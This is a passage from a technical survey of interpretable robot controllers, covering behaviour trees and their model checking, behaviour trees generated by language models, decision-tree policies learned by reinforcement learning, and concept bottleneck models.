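| keep clear of people | success | running |
| part in gripper? | failure | not ticked |
| pick part from bin | running | halted |
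| have the part | running | halted |
| put part on tray | not ticked | not ticked |
| fetch a part | running | running |

At tick 41, the first branch returns running, so the root does not reach the second. Picking stops because the root is a reactive sequence, which halts any later child that is still active when an earlier one returns failure or running (*Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications*, 2024). Once the person leaves, "cell empty?" succeeds and picking starts again.

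The log shows that the arm stopped because "cell empty?" returned failure. In a real cell, a separate safety-rated system would have to stop the arm in any case.

A behaviour tree's designer usually has to include each recovery in advance. If the bin runs out of parts, "pick part from bin" fails, and the whole tree fails with it because it has no branch for an empty bin. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that ordinary behaviour trees are insufficient when a robot has to restructure its behaviour or reinterpret its mission while running.

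### When readable rules interact

A single hand-written rule, such as "If a person is in the cell, hold still", is usually easy to trace. A controller with many rules is harder to trace, even though people wrote them all, because the robot's behaviour depends on how the rules combine. A set of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs, and any pair whose conditions can be true together may conflict. Someone who adds another rule is unlikely to check it against all 200.

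In a behaviour tree, the order of the branches settles most conflicts, so a reader can see the priorities, but those priorities can still be wrong. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated an earlier Mars rover example, checked whether the rover always hibernates in a storm, and found that it doesn't, because low power takes priority over hibernation.

A robot's behaviour can also depend on details of a node that the drawing of the tree doesn't show. In the bin robot's tree, "hold still" has to return running for as long as the person is there. If its programmer had it return success once the arm stopped, the first branch would succeed and the robot would go on to pick a part with the person still in the cell.

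Some sequence nodes also have memory, so they resume at the child that was running instead of repeating finished steps. With such a node at the root, tick 41 would go straight to the picking branch without checking the cell. This mistake is easier to make because libraries define the nodes differently. Serbinowska and colleagues note that a plain sequence in the Python library PyTrees corresponds to a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, the other widely used library.

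They found an error of this kind in a published drone controller, which they had recreated as closely as their software allowed. The drone was supposed to land whenever its battery became critical. But if the battery was low at first, the drone started a navigation manoeuvre, and a node with memory kept resuming it. The tree then skipped the battery checks, so the drone didn't land when the charge became critical. Every node was readable, but the fault appeared only over a series of ticks.

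### What model checking can prove

Serbinowska and colleagues found the drone's fault with a model checker. The engineer gives the program a precise model of the controller and its surroundings, and a property that should always hold. The program then checks all possible executions of the model and returns the path to any violation it finds, as AIhub's *Interview with Christopher Chandler* (2024) explains.

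For the bin robot, the property might be that "pick part from bin" never runs in a tick when "cell empty?" is false. The tree above satisfies this as long as "hold still" never returns success. If the root were a memory node, the checker would return a two-tick counterexample in which the arm starts picking in an empty cell and keeps picking after a person enters.

The property "every part eventually reaches the tray" fails in both versions, because the person might never leave. Serbinowska and colleagues describe a similar case, a simulated drone that may move in any direction at each tick. The drone isn't certain to reach its goal, since it could fly north and south forever, but the checker confirms that it can always still reach it. Engineers have to decide whether they need a guarantee that the robot will reach its goal or only that it always can.

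A model checker can handle large trees if the translation into its language is efficient. A naive translation treats each visit to a node as a separate step, while Serbinowska and colleagues' tool, BehaVerify, treats a whole tick as one step. In tests on artificial trees of increasing size, BehaVerify checked a tree of 2,055 nodes in about 2 or 154 seconds, depending on the logic used to state the property. The naive translation already exceeded a five-minute limit on a tree of 519 nodes. With BehaVerify's method, the number of states depends on the variables and their possible values rather than on the number of nodes. The drone model had more than 7 million reachable states, and checking a limit on the drone's height took 87 seconds.

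The method also works for some trees that contain neural networks. In one test, a network steered a drone on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network had only 10,000 possible inputs, so BehaVerify ran it on all of them and stored the outputs in a table. The checker proved that neither of two trained networks would ever steer the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the network with perfect accuracy on its training data would always get the drone to any goal not inside an obstacle. The other network was 99.95% accurate, and the checker found a case in which the drone stopped and never reached its goal. Building such a table isn't feasible for a network that takes in camera images.

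These proofs apply to a model. BehaVerify assumes that nodes return instantly and that the surroundings change only between ticks. For the bin robot, "cell empty?" would be either true or false in the model, so the proof wouldn't cover a scanner that misses a person. The program on the robot can also differ from the model. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that reduces this risk by turning a tree into a formal model that engineers can check offline and then run on the robot.

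A checker also tests only the properties in its specification. The drone's behaviour tree had been an example for another verification tool, BT2Fiacre, which didn't flag the battery fault because the original specification didn't mention the battery.

### Size and upkeep in practice

State machines were the standard way to coordinate robot skills for decades. Ghzouli and colleagues (2022) report that the navigation software of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework, relied mainly on hierarchical state machines. In ROS 2, its developers made behaviour trees the main way to customise navigation. Open-source projects used the two main behaviour tree libraries almost ten times as much in 2021 as in 2018. Serbinowska and colleagues list uses of behaviour trees outside research code, including a mining robot that assembles explosive charges and places them in the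 rock face.

In the 2022 study, the researchers collected 2,507 state machines and 658 behaviour trees from GitHub and examined 75 of each. On average, the state machines had nine states, and the trees had 26 nodes and were about five levels deep. The bin robot's tree had eight nodes. The typical open-source controller is small enough to read in full, and controllers with hundreds of states seem to be exceptions. Factory code may well be larger, but companies rarely publish it on GitHub.

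Maintenance is a more common problem than size. In 48% of the trees and 29% of the state machines, developers had reused a task by copying it and modifying the copy. If someone later corrects the original, the copies keep the fault. Much of a behaviour tree's logic is in the program code behind its nodes, which the graphical tools cannot display or edit. For example, a programmer can make "pick part from bin" retry after a slip without changing the diagram.

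In a study still under peer review, Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues followed a team at a car manufacturer for three months. The team's robot arm picks items from boxes, much like the bin robot. Its previous software combined a planner with state machines. Although this made the logic explicit, a safety expert who hadn't helped develop the software found the decisions behind its sequences hard to follow, which made risk assessments difficult. The software lacked documentation, and its graphical display had become obsolete.

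The team switched to a behaviour tree and ran into a different problem. One participant reported that even a short sequence with few alternatives caused a "branching explosion". In the researchers' survey of 34 practitioners, 84% of those who answered the question found it hard to decide how much detail to put in a tree. Respondents split evenly (43% each way) on whether too much detail makes a tree harder to change. They also said that trees made robot decisions clearer and helped teams communicate, but they all already used behaviour trees, and the survey didn't test their understanding.

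There is some evidence that behaviour trees are easier to modify than state machines. In *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022) compared the effort needed to change a behaviour tree and a fault-tolerant state machine for a simulated robot that fetches items. The tree took less effort, which they attribute to its modularity.

### Trees written by language models

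Language models can now write behaviour trees from a spoken or written command. The format suits this use because, as *CommandSwarm* (2026) notes, people can inspect the tree, and software can reject it if it breaks the syntax or calls a skill that isn't allowed. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) extends the approach to models that work from images.

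*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) tests the limits of automatic checks on behaviour trees written by a language model. The robot's software gives the model a list of skills, their parameters and the permitted control nodes. The model writes a tree, and a validation program checks it against the list before the robot runs it. If the tree fails, the model gets an error message and tries again.

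In 60 simulated tasks, Gemma4:31b, a small open model, produced a valid behaviour tree at the first attempt 51 times but completed only 30 tasks. In five of the 30 failures, it never produced a valid tree. In the other 25, the tree passed validation but failed while running or finished without achieving the goal. Many of these tasks involved searching several places in turn, which requires a fallback node. With ready-made fragments for such patterns, the model completed 50 tasks. Sonnet 4.6, a larger commercial model, completed 56 without the fragments and 58 with them.

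Validation can't detect a valid tree that does something other than what was requested. The researchers also gave the models ten requests that the robot had no skills for, on both a simulated and a physical robot, and the models refused only five to seven of them. When asked to call the elevator, for example, a model wrote a tree that used the skills for navigating and waiting. On the physical robot, a request to pan back and forth produced a tree that made the robot spin continuously.

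Someone therefore has to compare the tree with what the user meant. Salfity and colleagues suggest that the model could summarise its tree in plain language, or that an operator or developer could read the tree directly, but they didn't test either. A summary is easier to read, but the model that misunderstood the command would also write it. Anyone reading the tree directly would have to check the order of the branches, the nodes with memory, the values each skill returns and the situations that no branch covers. The system is intended for operators who lack the expertise to do this.

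Carefully reviewing a tree would also probably take longer than generating it, and each new command needs another review. Sonnet 4.6 took 50 to 70 seconds per tree, and preliminary tests suggest 5 to 10 seconds once the model already has the robot's skill list. Engineers could instead write a fixed set of safety properties once and have a model checker test every new tree against them. This check would catch a tree that picks parts while someone is in the cell, but not one that fetches the wrong part. Salfity and colleagues' validation program doesn't include such a check.

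## Decision trees learned from data

A learning algorithm can choose and order a controller's tests, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The most common readable result is a decision tree policy. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff et al., 2025) defines a decision tree as one in which every inner node has a test, such as x > 3, and exactly two children, and every leaf has an output. In a policy, that output is an action. The controller starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test's result, and carries out the action at the leaf it reaches.

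### Why ordinary training doesn't fit

Learning a tree is fairly easy if every recorded state already has the right action attached. CART, a standard algorithm, tries many possible tests, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each half of the data. One measure of how mixed a node is, the Gini impurity, is

1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the node's examples that have action k. It is 0 when all the examples have the same action and 0.5 when two actions are equally common.

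Robots often have no such labels. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. A neural network can learn from these rewards by gradient training, which estimates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the reward and then adjusts every parameter slightly to increase it.

Gradients can't be used to adjust a hard test. Suppose a tree tests whether an obstacle is closer than 0.5 m, and the recorded distances are 0.3, 0.42, 0.61 and 0.9 m. Moving the threshold to 0.51 m sends every reading down the same branch as before, so the gradient is zero. Moving it past 0.61 m abruptly changes the action for that reading, and the gradient doesn't exist at that jump. The choice between testing distance and testing speed can't change gradually either. Vos and Verwer (2024) add in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for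 Reinforcement Learning* that altering a single node can drastically change the tree's predictions.

### Copying a trained network

One way around this is to train a neural network first and have a tree imitate it. The network, or teacher, supplies an action for each state, and CART fits a tree to these examples. But if the examples come only from the teacher's runs, the tree's small errors can take it into states the teacher never visited. The DAgger algorithm therefore runs the current tree, records the teacher's action for each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree.

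DAgger treats all mistakes alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each state s the weight

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected total reward from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the robot takes action a once and then follows the teacher. The difference is how much reward the robot would lose by taking the worst possible action. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data in proportion to these weights. In cart-pole, a simulated cart moves left or right to balance a pole. A wrong push might lose one point of future reward when the pole is upright, but 100 points when it is about to fall. The second state would then appear 100 times as often in the training data, and CART would use more of the tree's tests to choose the right action there.

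Bastani and colleagues use a simple corridor to show why counting a policy's disagreements with its teacher isn't enough. The teacher walks left and turns off at one spot to collect the largest reward. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at that spot, but it earns nothing. There is a slightly smaller reward at the right end, so a policy that always walks right earns nearly as much as the teacher despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

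On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed one of 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, their trees had 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively. The trees took seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and velocity, rather than the screen image. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014, close to its teacher's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes.

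VIPER's advantage over DAgger-style copying seems to shrink when the trees are small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using trees at most eight tests deep. On cart-pole, VIPER scored 480 out of 500 and DAgger-style copying scored 476. The perfect cart-pole score in the VIPER paper came from an easier version of the task, with 200 steps instead of 500.

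### Training the tree directly

The alternative is to change the tree so that gradient training works. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

where x is the list of sensor readings, w gives a weight to each reading, b is the threshold, and α controls how steep the curve is. The value y is the share of the decision that goes down the "true" branch, and the rest goes down the other. Every parameter now has a useful gradient, but the tree is hard to read because each test mixes all the readings and every leaf contributes to the action.

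Earlier researchers trained a soft tree and then hardened it by keeping only the reading with the largest weight at each node and turning the curve into a step. This can ruin the policy. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a soft tree with a perfect score of 1,000 at balancing a pendulum scored 5 after hardening.

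The Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT) hardens the tree at every step of training. For example, if a node has two readings with weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold b of 1, it keeps only the first reading, which has the larger weight. Its test becomes 2x₁ − 1 > 0, or x₁ > 0.5. The tree uses this hard test to choose the action, but the training algorithm uses the gradient of the soft version to adjust all the parameters, including the weight of the omitted reading. A different reading can therefore take over later. This is a workaround, because the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one that chose the action, but it allows the robot to run the same hard tree that chose actions during training.

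An ICCT's leaf can also contain a small formula. For a set S of selected readings, the leaf controller computes

action = Σ_{j∈S} (βⱼxⱼ + φⱼ)

where training sets the constants β and φ and selects the readings, while the designer decides how many there are. In one tree for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad, a path reads as follows: if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, then set the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. The side engines have a similar formula. A leaf with no selected readings just contains a constant.

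Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on six simulated tasks, four of them in driving. Their largest gain was on a multi-lane ring road, where the controller had to smooth the flow of traffic by accelerating and changing lanes:

| Controller | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ICCT, one reading per leaf formula | 141 | 1,269.6 |
| ICCT, three readings per leaf formula | 269 | 1,280.8 |
| Tree copied from the largest network with DAgger | 122 | 1,249.4 |
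| Small network | 221 | 646.4 |
| Medium network | 3,266 | 1,239.5 |
| Largest network | 83,458 | 1,011.9 |

The ICCT paper reports gains of up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% appears to compare the best ICCT with the average of the three networks. Against the medium network alone, the gain is about 3%. The parameter ratio matches the largest network, which has 310 to 592 times as many parameters as the ICCTs in the table. The tree copied with DAgger also scored higher than all three networks, so the networks' poor training on this task may account for much of the gain.

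On the other tasks, the best ICCTs roughly matched the networks, but ICCTs with the simplest leaves sometimes performed worse. In Lunar Lander, an ICCT with one reading per formula scored 190, an ICCT with all eight readings in each formula scored 300, and the largest network scored 298. All these controllers received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so the results are weak evidence about robots that work from camera images.

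### Newer direct methods

Vos and Verwer keep the hard tree and avoid calculating its gradient altogether. Their method works out how the tree's outputs should change, which is an ordinary gradient calculation, and then fits a new tree to the adjusted outputs

Y − η∇L(Y)

where Y stands for the current outputs, L for the error to reduce and η for the size of the adjustment. If braking went better than expected in some states, for example, the new tree's targets give braking a higher probability there. The method keeps the new tree only if it improves the objective.

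With at most 16 leaves per tree, this method scored 494 on cart-pole, compared with 367 for VIPER. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better, VIPER scored −207 and this method scored −628. The quality of VIPER's teacher probably explains part of these results. The kind of network that VIPER imitates averaged only 306 on cart-pole but did well on the pendulum, at −154.

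Marton and colleagues' SYMPOL also trains hard trees directly. Like an ICCT, it uses hard tests to choose actions and a soft gradient for training, but each leaf contains only fixed outputs, so the reader has no formulas to work through. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL differs from earlier methods mainly in that it fits into standard reinforcement learning algorithms without changing them. A neural network still estimates future rewards during training but plays no part in choosing actions.

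The difficulty was keeping training stable, because a change near the root of the tree can send most states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, eventually 128 times the initial amount, and averages its gradients over larger batches. Without the larger batches, its average score across five control tasks fell from 0.99 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

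SYMPOL's finished trees averaged 50.5 nodes. They reached the maximum score of 500 on cart-pole and came fairly close to a neural network on the pendulum task (−323 against −191), where a copied tree eight tests deep scored −854. They did much worse on Lunar Lander, scoring −57 against the network's 241. That was still better than the copied trees in the same study, but solving the task normally requires a score of 200.

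Marton and colleagues also found a fault by reading a tree. They trained a simulated agent to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. It succeeded every time, but its tree had no test for the goal. The agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, which was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural policies failed in the same way, but finding the fault in them would have required the right test case. A new tree trained with random positions included a test for the goal and solved the changed grids.

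### Keeping trees small

A robot arm is harder for a tree to control than movement on a grid, because the arm has many joints and each can move by any amount. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) simplified the problem by letting the tree choose among learned skills. They cut recordings of a simulated arm into short segments and trained a network to represent each segment by one of 16 skills. A soft tree then learned through reinforcement learning which skill to use next. Finally, they fitted a hard tree to the soft tree's choices, using only the more successful runs.

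In a simulated kitchen, the hard tree had 64 leaves and completed 3.25 of 4 subtasks on average. A comparable neural method completed 3.08, a difference well within the variation between runs. A conventional tree that copied the neural method's movements had 987 leaves and completed 2.11. On a harder set of kitchen subtasks, the neural method completed slightly more than the hard tree, 2.82 against 2.62. When Wen, Li and colleagues cut the 64-leaf tree to a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves, it still completed 3.03 subtasks.

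The skills themselves are still neural networks, as in the bread robot, but here they also lack descriptive names. A leaf selects something like "skill 7", and the researchers had to run each skill separately to see which subtasks it could complete.

Chakraborty and colleagues make decision trees smaller without changing any decisions. The same group of tests may appear in several places in an ordinary tree, but their predicate decision diagrams include it once, with several branches leading to it. For example, if a robot applies the same distance tests with and without a load, the reader has to check them only once. To find these repetitions, the method puts the tests in a fixed order along every path, which can also make a diagram larger. The method can also produce impossible branches, such as one for a temperature that is at most 19 but above 20, so a further step removes them.

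In half of their cases, the diagrams were no larger than the corresponding trees. The researchers exactly reproduced controllers that other programs had already computed, so they didn't have to trade performance for size. The method can't simplify a controller whose decisions really are complicated.

Pruning changes a tree's decisions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026, under revision) compares three ways of pruning trees copied from neural networks. The first limits the depth, and the second turns a node into a leaf once most of its examples have the same action. The third counts how often the controller visits each node, removes the least visited ones, runs the policy again and reverses the cut if the reward falls too far. The third method did best on most tasks.

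On a version of Lunar Lander with continuously adjustable engines, it cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the score fell from 89.8% to 78.4% of the teacher's. The decline was uneven. A tree with 116 leaves reached only 52.4%, and scores varied so much between runs that the good result at 32 leaves may be partly due to chance. Still, the pruned tree's score of 206 is close to the scores Paleja and colleagues got on this task with two other kinds of 32-leaf tree, 192 with direct training and 185 with DAgger. For trees of this size on this task, it seems to make little difference whether they are trained directly or by copying a teacher.

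Pruning rarely visited branches is risky for a robot, because the branch that handles a person stepping into its path might hardly ever run. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. That check protects the branch only if the test runs include such a person and the reward penalises hitting them. An engineer could exempt safety branches from pruning, or check the required properties again after pruning.

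### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Such a check can be very simple. Suppose a mobile robot measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle in metres and its own speed v in metres per second. Training has produced this tree:

```
v ≤ 0.1?
├─ yes: creep
└─ no:  d < 0.5?
        ├─ yes: stop
        └─ no:  d < 1.5?
                ├─ yes: slow
                └─ no:  cruise
```

The safety requirement is that the robot must stop whenever d is below 0.5. Each leaf covers a range of speeds and distances, which an engineer can read off its path:

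| Leaf | Speed | Distance | Possible when d < 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| creep | v ≤ 0.1 | any | yes |
| stop | v > 0.1 | d < 0.5 | yes |
| slow | v > 0.1 | 0.5 ≤ d < 1.5 | no |
| cruise | v > 0.1 | d ≥ 1.5 | no |

The "creep" leaf violates the requirement. At d = 0.3 and v = 0.05, for example, the robot creeps forwards. The same would happen after every emergency stop, because the robot's speed would then be zero and the tree would select "creep". Trial runs that ended when the robot stopped could easily miss this.

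Moving the distance test to the root repairs the tree:

```
d < 0.5?
├─ yes: stop
└─ no:  v ≤ 0.1?
        ├─ yes: creep
        └─ no:  d < 1.5?
                ├─ yes: slow
                └─ no:  cruise
```

Every leaf except "stop" now requires d to be at least 0.5, so the requirement holds for every possible pair of readings. The repair changes the action only where the original tree was wrong. As a side effect, a robot that stops 0.4 m from a wall will stay there, because the tree has no action for backing away.

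A program can do the same for larger trees. Paleja and colleagues show that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of readings, even if the leaves contain linear formulas. They note that exact checks are far harder for neural networks and often feasible only for certain designs.

The same ranges show how large a sensor error must be to change a decision. At d = 0.6 and v = 0.5, the repaired tree selects "slow", and a distance error of just over 0.1 m would make it select "stop". Bastani and colleagues calculated this margin for their 769-node Pong tree at five random states, taking just under 3 seconds for each. For a neural network playing the same game, a specialised program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

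### Proving that the whole system is safe

The repaired tree always selects "stop" below 0.5 m, but the robot may still hit the obstacle. If someone steps out in front of it while it is moving at 1.2 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, it needs

v² / 2a = 1.2² / (2 × 1) = 0.72 m

to come to a halt, where a is the deceleration. The tree meets its requirement and the robot crashes anyway. With these brakes, half a metre is enough only at speeds up to 1 m/s, and less than that if the software reacts late or the person is walking towards the robot.

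A proof that the robot never hits anything has to cover the closed loop, in which the sensor readings determine the action, the action moves the robot, and the movement changes the next readings. The proof therefore needs both the tree and a model of how the robot moves. Worn brakes or a wet floor could make that model wrong.

Bastani and colleagues checked whether a decision tree controller could ever lose a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree selects one of three paddle movements, so they could write every step as a set of linear equations and inequalities. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, to look for any starting position from which the controller would lose. To cover a game of any length, they only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half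 of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps.

The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in trials, but the solver found a losing case. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers could fix this by adding a test at the root that selects a safer movement in that region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the controller never loses from the starting positions they considered. The proof assumes a minimum vertical speed for the ball and no friction. The researchers couldn't produce such a proof for the original Atari game because they had no model of its motion.

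Cart-pole required more approximation because the pole's motion is not linear. Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole doesn't fall during the first ten steps of a 200-step task, using a linear version of the equations of motion that is accurate only when the pole is nearly upright. The tree in this proof had one test and two leaves.

They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the target position and don't just avoid falling. Neither the neural network nor the tree copied from it was stable, even though the tree had a perfect score. They had to copy a classical controller instead, using a tree with linear formulas in the leaves. They could then prove stability for starting states very close to the target, using a polynomial approximation of the motion. An arm with seven joints that touches and moves objects is much harder to model than either system,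 and Bastani and colleagues offer no such proof even for half-cheetah.

### When the tree is only a copy

A proof about a tree doesn't apply to the network the tree imitates. In toy Pong, the losing case didn't occur with the original network, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network had other losing cases. This doesn't matter much if the tree runs the robot, but if a manufacturer keeps the network in the robot and supplies the tree as documentation, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation.

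A tree can score very differently from the neural network it was trained to copy. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves, yet on half-cheetah the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. On a simulated walking robot, the scores were 1,815 and 3,917. Trees sometimes outscore the network, as on one version of Lunar Lander (233 for the tree against 149 for the network), perhaps because a simpler policy leaves out some of the network's mistakes. But a higher score is still evidence that the tree behaves differently from the network.

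### Tests that mean little to a reader

A short tree can still be hard to understand if its tests use the wrong quantities. The mobile robot's safe stopping distance depends on the square of its speed, so the boundary between "stop" and "slow" should be a curve. Tests that each compare one reading with a fixed number can only approximate this curve with a staircase, and each extra step requires another test. If an engineer supplies the difference between d and v²/2a as a third reading, the tree needs only one test, and its meaning is obvious.

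Learning algorithms select readings without regard to their meaning. SkillTree's kitchen trees split on the positions of the arm's joints and of nearby objects. A test such as "the third joint is below 0.4" is exact, and a program can verify it, but a reader can't tell from it whether the arm is near the kettle. The problem is worse with camera images, because a test on the brightness of one pixel can refer to the microwave in one picture and to a passing sleeve in the next. Reordering or pruning the tree won't make such a test informative.

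Bastani and colleagues avoided this in Pong by extracting positions and velocities from the screen before passing them to the tree, an approach they considered reasonable for safety-critical systems. The bread robot's named predicates serve the same purpose.

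## Concept bottleneck models

When a robot's only input is a camera image, something has to turn the pixels into named quantities before a readable decision tree can use them. A concept bottleneck model does this with a neural network that predicts a fixed list of named concepts. A second component then makes the decision from those concepts alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, although earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had worked in a similar way. The model is

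c = g(x), y = f(c)

where x is the image, g the network that predicts the concepts c, and f the part that turns them into a decision y. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour. The concepts form a bottleneck because f never receives the image. In the bread robot, g is the image-recognition network with its 11 outputs, and f is the decision tree.

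The design doesn't require f to be readable. The f in the X-ray model was a small neural network, so a doctor could see which concepts went into the grade but not how the network combined them.

### Training the two parts

Each training example needs an image, the correct decision and the correct value of every concept. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For true-or-false concepts, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the microwave door is open and the network gives "microwave door open" a value of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, compared with about 1.61 for a value of 0.2.

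For one example, the whole loss is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here y and cⱼ are the correct decision and the correct value of concept j, L_Y and L_Cⱼ are their losses, and λ sets the weight given to the concepts. Joint training adjusts f and g together to minimise this sum. Koh and colleagues compared it with two ways of training f and g separately. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns to decide from the correct concept values. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.

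These methods differ in what f can learn from g's errors. Suppose g gives "bread on plate" a value of 0.3 when the gripper holds bread above the plate, and 0.1 when the bread is elsewhere. An independently trained f was trained only on inputs of 0 or 1, so it could not learn what this difference means. With sequential training, f can learn that 0.3 means the bread will soon be on the plate. With joint training, g can also learn to widen the gap between the two values if that improves the decisions.

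An ordinary network without concepts misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The jointly trained concept model misidentified 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. Koh and colleagues say the joint model did better than the other two because joint training can modify the concepts. On the X-rays, all three versions did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better.

Concepts helped more when the background changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training. The researchers caution that an arbitrary list of concepts wouldn't necessarily give the same protection.

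### Correcting a concept by hand

Since f receives only the concepts, a person can replace a wrong one and recompute the decision, which is called intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated this by supplying the correct values from their data. On the X-rays, graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the 10 concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

When every concept was corrected, independently trained models benefited most, because their f had been trained on correct values. In a joint X-ray model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error. Training had put so little weight on the concepts that g's values no longer matched the named concepts well, and f had learned to rely on those uncorrected values.

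Intervention also requires that the decision depend on the concepts. If a network predicts concepts as an extra output alongside its decision, editing them doesn't change the decision, much as replacing DeepThinkVLA's printed reasoning with gibberish barely affected its success rate. Even in a true bottleneck, an intervention only changes the model's description of the world. Setting "bread inside microwave" to 1.0 helps only if the bread is there; otherwise it gives the tree a false input.

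### Where the labels come from

The X-ray labels came from radiologists. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. Hand labelling is expensive, and a new robot task usually needs a new list of concepts.

Concept values can also come from CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Its score for "a tail" can serve as the value of that concept without any hand labelling. But *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) points out that CLIP mixes up related concepts. In the paper's example, the value for a cat's tail is high even in pictures that show only the cat's face. A similar mix-up in a kitchen could give "bread inside microwave" a high value whenever both objects are in the picture.

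Wen and colleagues instead used a vision-language model to answer a yes-or-no question about each concept. For each task, a language model proposed concepts from the task description, the list of skills and the correct sequence of steps. People then removed any that were ambiguous, redundant, irrelevant or not visible from the side camera. GPT-5.1 labelled the training images, with instructions to answer "false" whenever it was uncertain, but it isn't needed once the robot is running. Replacing its labels with CLIP scores substantially reduced performance and made the trees larger.

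GPT-5.1 labelled only 35 of the bread task's 1,750 training images. The images are grouped in blocks of 50, each starting when a skill starts. GPT-5.1 labelled the first image in each block, and the other 49 inherited that image's labels. At 10 images per second, a block covers five seconds, so a door labelled "shut" may be partly open by the end. Wen and colleagues accept that some inherited labels are wrong and report that the shortcut worked well in practice.

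The instruction to answer "false" when uncertain may also change what a concept means. If the bread is hard to see through the closed microwave door, "bread inside microwave" then means "bread visibly inside microwave". A person reading the trace would probably assume the ordinary meaning.

Automatically written concepts can also make interventions less useful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that, in tests with synthetic pictures of robots, correct labels raised a concept bottleneck model's accuracy by 25.4% on the pictures where they were supplied. When a language model wrote the concepts, interventions lowered accuracy. Supplying a model's own answers lowered it about as much as supplying the correct ones, which suggests that much of the drop came from overwriting graded values with fixed settings for "true" or "false".

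### From pictures to actions

The values of a robot's concepts change as it works, and choosing the wrong skill can leave it in a scene that its training didn't cover. In bird classification, a concept such as wing colour doesn't depend on the previous photograph, and a mistake doesn't change the next one. A robot's right action can also depend on something that is no longer visible, such as whether it has already set the microwave's switch.

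Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents (SCoBots), introduced in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), handle motion by using several recent frames together. One component extracts objects and their properties from the frames, another computes relations between the objects, and a third selects an action. In Pong, for example, the objects might be the ball and the paddle, and a useful relation would be the distance between them. Developers can train each component separately. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) adds that the action selector must also be interpretable, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, because named inputs alone don't make it clear how the selector chooses an action.

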